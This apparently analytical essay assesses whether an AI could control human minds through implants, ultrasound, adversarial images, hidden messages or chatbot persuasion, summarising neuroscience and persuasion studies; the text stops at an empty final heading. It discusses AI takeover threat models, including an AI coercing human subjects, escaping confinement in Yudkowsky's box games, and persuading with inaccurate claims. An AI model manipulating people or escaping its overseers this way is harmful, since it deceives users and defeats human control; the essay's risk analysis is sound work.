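Ultrasound may help sooner with reading the brain, which matters because an AI would need much better recordings to learn the neural code. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows the blood vessels of a living person's brain, imaged through the intact skull. Aleph hopes to infer what neurons are doing from changes in blood flow. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that another startup, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound.

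Living cells could replace some of the wires. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* reports that stimulating grafted neurons activated distant parts of the brain, so the grafts had joined its circuits. Doctors have also transplanted neural tissue into a few patients to treat disease. The tissue often seemed to survive and connect, and the patients usually noticed no difference. That is reassuring about safety, but it also suggests that adding neurons to a brain does not by itself let anyone control the person's thoughts. The new cells grow their own connections, so an operator would still have to find out what each cell does.

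Other devices might reach the brain through an injection. MIT Media Lab's *Merging brain and AI at the nanoscale* describes Circulatronics, microscopic wireless devices that travel through the blood and settle in the brain. In mice, Deblina Sarkar's group attached them to immune cells, which carried them to an inflamed spot. A controller would need to get them to parts of the brain that are not inflamed.

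The most ambitious forecast comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that machines in the brain's smallest blood vessels will connect people's minds to computers in the 2030s. R&D World reports that he expects humans and machines to merge by 2045. Unlike wires, these machines would not take up too much space. One machine the size of a red blood cell for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would add up to about 8 milliliters, and most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimeter of a blood vessel. But each machine would need power, a way to find its place and stay there without blocking the vessel, and a way to communicate with the others. Nobody has built a machine that can do all this, even for a mouse.

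| Route | Shown in people | Shown in animals | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser implants | Decoding speech; artificial touch and spots of light | Simple shapes and letters, in monkeys | Writing a detailed scene or a thought |
| Ultrasound with added proteins | Ultrasound alone briefly changes brain activity | Changing one drive or giving a sensory cue, in rodents | Proteins throughout a human brain |
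| Grafted cells | Grafts survive, usually with no noticeable effect | Grafts activate distant areas | A two-way link to a computer |
| Injected devices | Nothing | Stimulating an inflamed spot, in mice | Reaching any chosen place |
| Machines in the blood | Nothing | Nothing | Reading and writing across the whole brain |

### What intelligence can speed up

Much of the remaining work is thinking, such as designing proteins, correcting for the shape of a skull, decoding recordings and choosing the next experiment. This work is slow mainly because people are slow at it, and a better AI might do a year of it in a day.

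The rest of the work happens in bodies, hospitals and factories. Hou's mice needed three weeks to make the new protein, a few days to recover and five days of training and testing. An AI that planned the experiment in one second would still have waited about a month for the result. Trials in people take longer, because some harms appear slowly. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (2025) notes that a gene delivered by the usual virus can stay active in neurons for years, and that the immune system may interfere with a second dose. According to the Focused Ultrasound Foundation (2026), two divisions of the US Food and Drug Administration must also jointly oversee the combination of ultrasound with gene therapy.

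Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, called Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project's time can go k times faster, the whole project goes faster by this factor:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose a brain interface would take people 20 years to develop, and an AI does the thinking 100 times faster. If thinking accounts for half of those 20 years, the project still takes about ten years. If it accounts for 90%, the project takes a little over two. The project's length depends far more on this share than on how clever the AI is, and nobody knows the share for a device that could write beliefs into a brain.

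The slow share can also shrink, because a good enough AI would skip most of the experiments that were going to fail and could run others at the same time. Scientists already do some of this. *Acoustically Targeted Gene Delivery for Non-Invasive Neuroengineering* describes how a team screened many variants of a virus in living rodents to find the ones that best enter neurons where ultrasound has been aimed, then extended the screening to monkeys.

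Simulation would save the most time, because an AI could test stimulation on a virtual brain. But a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is built from. The methods that map every connection between neurons work on dead tissue cut into very thin slices, so mapping a living person's brain this way would kill them. An AI could still learn how memory works in general from a generic virtual brain, but not what a particular person remembers of their childhood or which of their neurons are involved in remembering it.

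Robots could run laboratories day and night, and one already inserts Neuralink's electrodes. They would remove the shortage of skilled workers but would not make a wound heal or a gene switch on any sooner. They would also mostly work on animals such as mice and monkeys, which cannot tell an experimenter that they now hold a particular belief.

Coercing human subjects would remove the need for consent, and this has happened before. Meier's *Mind Control* (2025) recounts how the CIA's MKUltra program experimented on thousands of people from 1953 to 1973, some without their knowledge or consent. Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat* describes some of what Meier found. Experimenters played recordings on a loop to drugged, sleeping subjects to alter their personalities, and gave others strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some lost key memories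 or the ability to walk unaided. As far as Meier knows, the CIA didn't get very far toward controlling anyone.

MKUltra shows that cruelty does not make up for missing tools, but it can't show what a similar program would achieve with better ones. Captives could still spoil the search for the right stimulation by lying about what they believed. An AI that wanted to run such a program would also need buildings, guards, surgeons or surgical robots, and a way to stop outsiders from interfering. It would therefore need a great deal of power over people before it could start learning to control their minds. A government that already has that power could supply all of this, so this reply is more worrying when the AI works for a state.

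The fourth premise therefore holds for an AI that has only a data center. It weakens as the AI gains laboratories, human subjects and years to work with, and over several decades it is the premise most likely to fail.

### Implants by choice or by force

If people had already accepted brain devices that an AI could take over, the AI would not need to implant any itself. Several companies want healthy customers. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink wants to start implanting devices in healthy people by 2030, and documents reviewed by Bloomberg show that the company hopes to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031. At that rate, reaching a million people would take 50 years. A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster, and Merge's founders say they want as many people as possible to be able to use theirs. Altman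 himself has said he would not have anything implanted in his head, according to UNIAN.

Pugnet (2026) argues in *Phase Lock* that humans will lose control of AI unless they connect their brains to it, because keyboards and screens are too slow to steer something so capable. A faster link might help people give instructions. But if the link could also change brain activity, it would give a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, a new way to affect users.

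Jack Rafferty, a co-founder of the charity LEEP, worries more about governments and argues that BCIs could make a dictatorship permanent (Rafferty 2021). The state could read people's brains to find dissidents who had never spoken out, and use stimulation to punish disloyal thoughts with pain or make them impossible. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Democracies would still collapse occasionally, but the dictatorships that replaced them would never fall, so over time every country would end up a dictatorship.

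This argument is stronger about punishing disloyal thoughts than about making them impossible. Making them impossible would require something close to the neural code. Rafferty's evidence that stimulation can already evoke or suppress emotions includes Delgado's work from the 1960s, which was much cruder. Punishment would be easier, because even today's electrodes can cause distress, but the state would still have to detect the thoughts, which today's decoders can't do reliably. If decoders improved enough, a tyrant could frighten people into obedience without implanting beliefs, and the fear would be worse because people would have nowhere private to think.

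Imposing the devices would also be hard. A state that could force every citizen to have surgery would already control them fairly well. Starting with soldiers, prisoners or officials, or with wearable devices, would be more practical. According to the Harvard Gazette, Chinese schoolchildren wore devices in 2019 that tracked their brain waves to improve their concentration, until parents raised concerns. Such devices only measure brain activity, and not very well, but they are cheap and an authority can order people to wear them.

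People who take these dangers seriously disagree about how likely they are. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that the economist Bryan Caplan sees a 5% risk of permanent totalitarianism within the next thousand years, with technology for controlling behavior as one possible cause. 80,000 Hours itself thinks the risk is much lower. *Cause Area*, a proposal to a charitable funder, argues for deliberately developing the safer kinds of neurotechnology first. Rafferty considered a similar approach, satisfying consumers with good devices that only read brain activity and need no surgery, but feared this might increase demand for the dangerous kind.

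Meier concludes that BCIs could achieve some of MKUltra's original goals. He cites a patient with no criminal record who broke into a parked car while his deep brain stimulator was on and returned to normal when it was off. Meier told Harvard Gazette that nobody could produce such an effect at will. He warns that in the future "we may not be able to rely on technological limitations" a second time. The neuroscientist R. Douglas Fields, writing in Quanta Magazine in 2021, thought the technology was not close to anything resembling mind control. Fields was describing the technology at the time, so his view is compatible with Meier's warning.

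Optimists about the technology also expect uses that fall short of mind control. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, predicts that AI systems will read from and write to the brain within a decade. Its examples are restoring speech, letting paralyzed people control their surroundings and adjusting medical stimulation automatically.

### Signs to watch for

Several things would have to change before direct neural control became a realistic danger, and most of them would be visible in advance.

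For people without implants, the earliest warning would probably be a gene therapy that reaches most of a human brain from an ordinary injection into the blood. The Focused Ultrasound Foundation says this kind of delivery still has significant limitations for the brain. A successful trial would be excellent news for patients with brain diseases, but it would also mean that someone could make a person's neurons respond to ultrasound without opening the skull.

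A clearer sign would be an experiment that put chosen content into a monkey's brain without first recording that content in the same animal. The content might be a memory of a place the monkey had never visited. This would show that scientists had begun to learn the neural code for something more complicated than a smell. In people, the equivalent would be an implant that made new patients see the same detailed picture on the first try, without training. A large collection of brain recordings labeled with people's beliefs would be another warning sign.

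The social signs are easier to track. The most important is how many healthy people have brain devices that can stimulate as well as record, especially if the manufacturer can change the settings remotely and the user can't switch the device off.

Published trials and sales figures would not reveal a secret government program. MKUltra ran for twenty years, and the public learned about it only after it had ended.

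## Whether words, sounds or images could compel a person

An AI might not need a better implant to control someone, because it could affect their brain through their eyes and ears. Showing someone a picture changes the activity of millions of their neurons without surgery or gene therapy. The result is usually ordinary influence, and the question is whether words, sounds or images could ever compel a person.

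Words often force thoughts on people in a weak sense. Anyone who reads "white bear" will think of a white bear. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of one for five minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average the students rang it more than once a minute. But they didn't come to believe a bear was in the room, and controlling a person would require something much closer to forcing such a belief.

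### Levels of persuasion

People who write about AI risk use "superpersuasion" to mean the ability to persuade people better than any human can. The term covers abilities of very different strengths.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Does anyone have this power? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader | Explain a well-supported idea, but not talk someone into a favor | Yes |
| Ordinary persuader | Do as well as a good car salesman | Yes, many people and, in some experiments, chatbots |
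| Charismatic leader | Get followers to devote their lives to a cause | A few people, in the right circumstances |
| Personal persuader of millions | Do the same to a whole population, with a different approach for each person | Not yet |
| Hypnotic persuader | Make people act out of character, by means they cannot understand | No good evidence |
| Arbitrary controller | Produce any act the body is capable of with a sound or a sentence | No |

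Only the last two would be compulsion. An AI that could personally persuade millions would have more power than any dictator in history, but each listener could still refuse. Charisma also depends on the audience. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and he might have had no influence over a family with healthy children.

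Bryan Caplan told 80,000 Hours that even an infinitely intelligent being could not talk him into killing himself in the next ten seconds, because no "conceivable arrangement of words in the universe" would do it. He said more intelligence might shorten the time needed to convince him, but not to ten seconds, and perhaps no amount of time would be enough. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called trevor1 thought some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words should convince over 30% of people that wild animal welfare is really important, and that a superintelligence could write it.

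Both could be right. Readers persuaded by trevor1's perfect paragraph would be agreeing with a cause that has real arguments behind it, and up to 70% of readers might not be persuaded. Caplan chose suicide, which most people would resist with all their strength, so his example can't show that words are harmless. A sentence that would never make him kill himself might still get him to reveal a password. His confidence about sentences he has never heard is reasonable, but it isn't evidence.

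### The case that such an input exists

Every act a person can perform follows from some state of their brain, so a sender who could produce that state could cause the act. This doesn't show that the state can be produced through the eyes and ears. Someone who controls the light switches in a house can light any combination of windows, but a visitor who can only ring the doorbell can't choose which windows light up.

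A better argument comes from artificial neural networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network give a confidently wrong answer, such as calling a school bus an ostrich. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples. To make one from a picture X, an attacker looks for a new picture X′ that solves this problem:

maximize P(target | X′), with |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

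P is the probability that the network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect P, changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises P, and repeats this many times. Nobody had noticed this weakness when testing networks on ordinary photographs, so human brains may have similar weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

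The calculation requires the network's internal settings, and nobody has those for a brain. But an adversarial picture designed to fool several networks will often also fool one that the attacker has never seen, and it might fool a brain too.

### Pictures altered to mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They gave each of ten networks a stage that blurred pictures as the human eye does, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. Volunteers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

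People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same alteration applied upside down, so the mistakes were not caused only by a loss of image quality. In another test, volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers. They might, for example, have to call an airplane a cat or a dog after the team had altered the picture toward "dog". They chose the team's intended answer more often than chance would predict, but only when they answered quickly. One altered picture of a spider often looked like a snake when shown briefly. People who could look for as long as they liked generally gave the right answer.

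Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture, such as an omelet, and asked which looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. Averaged over all strengths of alteration, people picked the version the networks favored about 54 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one experiment, the figure was 52% for the weakest alteration, which changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A neural network that the team had not used to make the pictures matched those networks' choice 85.3% of the time.

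So the weakest alteration shifted about two answers in a hundred, on a question with no right answer. People could give those answers without believing that the omelet was a cat. When they were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes.

Both teams worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this. If the effect were as weak as it was with the omelets, it might change the result of a very close election if millions of people saw the photograph, but it would not compel any of them.

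Some researchers doubt that people and networks share even this much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the answer choices. Its images were more conspicuous than the omelets, so it doesn't refute Veerabadran and colleagues' result, but it is a reason not to expect the effect everywhere.

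There is also evidence that better networks produce stronger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial examples to find small changes to a picture that strongly disrupted what people saw in it, or made them see a chosen category instead. Random changes of the same size make no difference to people. A more capable AI would presumably have better models of human vision, so it could produce stronger effects still. But these effects would only make a picture look like something else, and the viewer would still decide what to do about it.

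### Images and sentences that drive neurons

Scientists can also design an image for its effect on particular neurons. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, worked with macaques that had electrodes in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They used a neural network to predict how each recording site would respond to any picture, then used it to design new pictures that would raise activity at chosen sites as much as possible. On average, these pictures made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The team could also raise activity at one site while keeping others fairly quiet, even when all of them responded to the same part of the scene. This is more selective than an electric current, which excites a scattering of cells around the electrode.

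The team did not try to make the monkeys do anything. Bashivan told Medical Xpress that the same approach might help treat disorders such as depression, given a good model of the neurons involved in emotion. That would be much harder, because V4 neurons respond mainly to what is in view, whereas emotions also depend on memories, hopes and sleep.

Later work has moved to higher stages of vision and to people. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) altered natural images instead of inventing new ones. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) designed images for chosen regions of the human visual cortex and tested them in a brain scanner, including on people other than those the images were designed for. In *MindPilot* (2026), a computer showed someone a picture,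 recorded their brain waves from the scalp, and used the recording to choose the next picture. In the test of regulating emotion, however, the computer relied on people's own ratings of how they felt, not their brain waves.

Sentences matter more than pictures for the question of persuasion. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The team used the scans to build a model, based on the early language model GPT-2, that predicted how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences by predicted response, and showed the highest and lowest to new people.

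In three new readers, the high-ranked sentences produced a response 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and the low-ranked sentences produced one 97.5% lower. When four other readers saw the sentences grouped in blocks, the differences were only 12.9% and 56.6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The team also had the model rewrite random sentences. In two readers, the rewritten sentences raised activity by 57%, but the attempt to lower it failed, probably because many of the rewritten sentences were little more than lists of words.

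The sentence "Turin loves me not, nor will" raised activity in the brain's language areas, while "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it. These areas respond more strongly to strange sentences than to plain ones. Tuckute and colleagues accurately call this control of neural activity, but the sentences control how strongly the language areas respond, not what the reader goes on to think.

### Seizures from flashing images

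Some images can override a person's will by causing a seizure. On December 16, 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashes about 12 times a second, and ambulances took some 685 Japanese viewers to hospital, many with seizures. In 2016 a stranger sent the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, a flashing image that gave him a seizure.

The flashes make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire at the same time, and in susceptible people the activity spreads. Roughly one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. They can protect themselves by looking away in time, but deciding to ignore the flashes doesn't help.

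A seizure is real compulsion, and someone could use it as a weapon, but the attacker can't choose what the victim thinks or does. Similarly, crashing a computer is much easier than making it write a particular letter. Hackers sometimes turn a crash into full control because they can study the machine's code. To do the same to a brain, they would need to know the neural code.

### Reasons to think compulsion is impossible

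The limited capacity of the senses does not by itself rule out compelling a person through words, sounds or images. Speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, so ten seconds of talk could not specify the state of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But a sender would not have to specify all of them, because the brain itself produces most of the response to a message. A single shout of "Fire!", for example, can empty a theater. Vision also carries far more information than speech, roughly 10 million bits per second for each eye. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, giving people more time to look weakened the effect, but it would have strengthened the effect if a shortage of information were the main obstacle.

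Because brains differ, words or images that affect one person may not affect another. This objection is stronger for beliefs than for perception. Tuckute and colleagues chose sentences using data from five people, and the sentences also worked on other people. Veerabadran and colleagues influenced perception without using any brain recordings. People's visual and language systems are similar enough to allow this, but their beliefs about their families, their employers and God vary far more.

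The sender also can't see the listener's state of mind, which matters most for a single message to a stranger. In a long conversation, every reply gives the sender some information, and a camera could add facial expressions. These still give a very incomplete picture of a brain, and people can hide what they think.

Finally, behavior may be too chaotic to steer, like the weather, where small disturbances can have large effects a week later. The experiments give this some support, because the model of the language areas had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual responses to single sentences and so accounted for only about 18% of the variation in them. But a sender who can keep making corrections does not need a perfect forecast. In simple laboratory games, software has biased players toward one option, without forcing any single choice, by deciding when each option would give a reward. It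 had to reward both options equally often.

These objections are strongest against the idea that a short message could make a stranger perform an exact act, and weaker against months of conversation. They also leave out people's ability to look again. The networks in the study by Elsayed and colleagues pass signals in one direction only, whereas the visual cortex has many connections running backward, which the team suggests may help people correct a false first impression. A listener can similarly take time over a decision or ask a friend, which is why con artists hurry their victims.

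### Deliberate attempts at mind control

In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5%. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to be meaningful. The Canadian broadcaster CBC tried the method in 1958, flashing "Telephone now" 352 times during a program, but calls did not increase. When it asked viewers to guess the message, nobody got it right, but many wrote that they had felt hungry or thirsty, apparently because they had heard about Vicary.

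Hidden messages can have small effects. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing the brand name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of subliminal techniques, but the evidence suggests that a message people can't perceive is usually weaker than one they can.

Hypnosis has stronger effects on a minority of people. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible volunteers that words would look like meaningless symbols. Most people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading the word. After the suggestion, the mismatch no longer slowed these volunteers. Words had stopped a normally automatic process, which is some of the best evidence for the hypnotic level of persuasion. However, the volunteers were cooperating,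 and the same suggestion had little effect on people who were not suggestible.

Whether hypnosis can make people do terrible things is harder to test. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told hypnotized volunteers to pick up a venomous snake and to throw acid at an assistant. Most tried, and hidden safeguards prevented any harm. But people pretending to be hypnotized did the same. Both groups assumed the experimenters would not let anyone get hurt, so trust in the experimenters explains the result as well as hypnosis does.

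"Brainwashing" became a popular word during the Korean War, when captured American airmen falsely confessed to dropping germ weapons. After the fighting ended, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with their captors, while about 4,400 others came home. Many Americans suspected that China had a secret method. In 1956 Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, who had studied the subject for the CIA, concluded that the interrogators used old police methods such as isolation, lack of sleep, hunger and endless questioning. These methods could break down people's resistance and get them to sign almost anything, but rarely changed their beliefs for long. The airmen took back their confessions after their release, and most of the 21 eventually returned to the United States.

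The CIA was looking for such a method. Besides the recordings and electric shocks, its MKUltra program gave people LSD and paid for research on hypnosis. In a 1954 experiment under an earlier program, a CIA officer hypnotized a secretary who was afraid of guns and had her fire an unloaded one at a sleeping colleague. The officer doubted that this would work outside the office, where the person would have less reason to trust him. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKUltra, eventually judged its drugs and techniques too unpredictable to be useful in operations. He had most of the files destroyed in 1973, so the record is incomplete, but the CIA would have had little reason to give up a reliable method.

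### What human failure leaves open

These people had crude tools and few subjects, and could only guess at what to try. Bashivan's pictures came from a search that no artist or psychologist could have done by hand. An AI could also test messages on millions of people and record every result.

Ordinary conversation has also ruled out few of the strings of words that might compel a person. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> strings of ten words. If everyone who ever lived had spoken 16,000 words a day for 50 years, they would have said fewer than 10<sup>20</sup> words in total, so people have tried almost none of the possible strings.

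However, if some string could compel nearly everyone, there should also be weaker ones that compel a few people, or force some small act such as raising a hand. Preachers, advertisers, interrogators and cult leaders have had good reason to look for such strings, but have found only flattery, fear, repetition and isolation. This makes an irresistible sentence unlikely, though it doesn't prove that none exists. An adversarial example can also look like noise, and far less effort has gone into searching for noise that affects people than into rhetoric.

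In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, played an AI locked in a box in a series of role-plays. Another person played a gatekeeper who had promised to keep it there, and they talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky got the gatekeeper to let him out in three of his five games. Some people think this shows what a clever AI could do with words. The games can show that a determined person sometimes changes his mind in an evening, but they can't show how, because Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. They also can't show whether a real guard would do the same, because the gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the subject, they knew they were typing to a man, and letting him out released no actual AI.

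Prisoners sometimes persuade prison staff to help them escape. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, with tools that Joyce Mitchell, an employee, had smuggled in. One of them had won her help by charming her for months, not by saying a single irresistible sentence.

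## Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots already change people's minds by giving them information and arguments. Researchers have measured this in more than 100,000 conversations. The effects are large when people have agreed to discuss a subject, but so far they look small when people haven't.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement about, say, immigration. They then chat with an AI that has instructions to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated instead. Answers drift a little even when nobody argues, so the researchers compare the two groups:

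effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating after a neutral chat

Researchers assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups similar at the start. They usually also adjust for each person's first rating.

The result is an average, so an effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, compares a ten-point shift to that of a drinker who mildly dislikes beer, hears out the barman and ends up lukewarm about it, but would still rather have wine.

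Some experiments instead count how many people support a policy. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has shifted ten points on the scale, but in a count of supporters she counts as one whole new supporter. The same conversations can therefore produce a bigger number when researchers count supporters, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The hardest test so far compared chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of them on ten British policy questions, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. These people each exchanged typed messages with a partner, usually for about 15 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. The AI models came from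 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best, and had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance to win £1,000.

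| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

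Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of it, in which they could argue with the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could have been chance. In comparisons within the same experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

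The gap closed when the team made some of the AI models write replies of about the same length as the debaters', at the same speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. The difference between the restricted models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

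The likely reason is the amount of information. An unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. This correlation between group averages is weak evidence about any one conversation, but it is consistent with what happened when the team cut the AI's output.

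The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

So the AI won largely by typing more, which is a real advantage but not a special power over the mind. The rules of the experiment added to this advantage, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. They were also strangers to their partners, and a friend or a family doctor might have done better. The experiments did not test spoken or face-to-face arguments.

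### Donations and other actions

Someone trying to control people would usually care more about what those people do than what they think. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before choosing how much to give, each person chatted with either Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years.

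Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of the difference came from its donors giving larger amounts. The money was real, but each participant had only £1 to give, which the researchers had provided a few minutes earlier.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT or another person. Neither kind of advice, however, changed how much they gave. The sum was larger than in the Save the Children study, although only a winner would have to give any of it away, and the chatbot was there to advise people, not to raise money. Either difference could explain the conflicting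 results.

Persuading people to act may also take different methods from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. But a chatbot's effect on opinions poorly predicted its effect on actions, and conversations with a lot of information were less effective at getting people to act. Claude's instructions in the charity experiment were therefore to explain what a donation would achieve.

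### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An AI's persuasiveness might come from its size, training, instructions or knowledge of the user. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, which was about 10.6 points for the best models of the time. On that trend, doubling the effect would take nearly five million times as much computing power. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the trend gives no sign that size alone will soon produce a model people can't resist.

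Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a mass of text, made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also tried training for persuasion directly, by building a second model to predict how well each possible reply would persuade the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of two freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points.

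Tailoring the arguments to the listener added just 0.4 points on average, which is surprising given how often people worry about political messages built from personal data. However, the models had only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and at most nine facts such as age and party. A chatbot that had talked with someone every day for two years would have far more information, and these experiments can't show how much more persuasive that would make it.

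The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions told the models to provide facts and evidence, but it also made their claims less accurate. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* reports that the share of accurate claims from one OpenAI model fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to load the conversation with information.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) later gave newer models the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of supporters rose from 17 to 20 percentage points, but GPT-5's fell from 20 to 11, so more facts do not always make a chatbot more persuasive. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may suggest this mainly to people who are already being persuaded.

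The clearest evidence that facts help chatbots persuade comes from a study of people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and then had a chatbot argue against it. Participants' initial confidence in their theory was about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers removed one element of the conversation at a time to see which one the chatbot's persuasive effect depended on.

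| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| People know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| People hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. This may be why having the AI write half as much did not visibly weaken the effect here, although slowing it made such a difference against the debaters. The shorter conversations also still contained about 18 factual claims each.

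In a second experiment, one tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a chat on an unrelated topic by 1.4. Most people still believed their theory afterward. Of those who began on the believing side of the scale, 23% ended on the other side after a full conversation.

Costello and colleagues think people might persuade others as well as the chatbot does if they had the same evidence. If so, the chatbot's advantage is that it can answer whatever reason a believer gives, from the melting point of steel to the shadows in a photograph of the Moon. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence is hardly being controlled. But the debating experiments suggest that a chatbot can use the same method with bad evidence.

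### Elections and lasting effects

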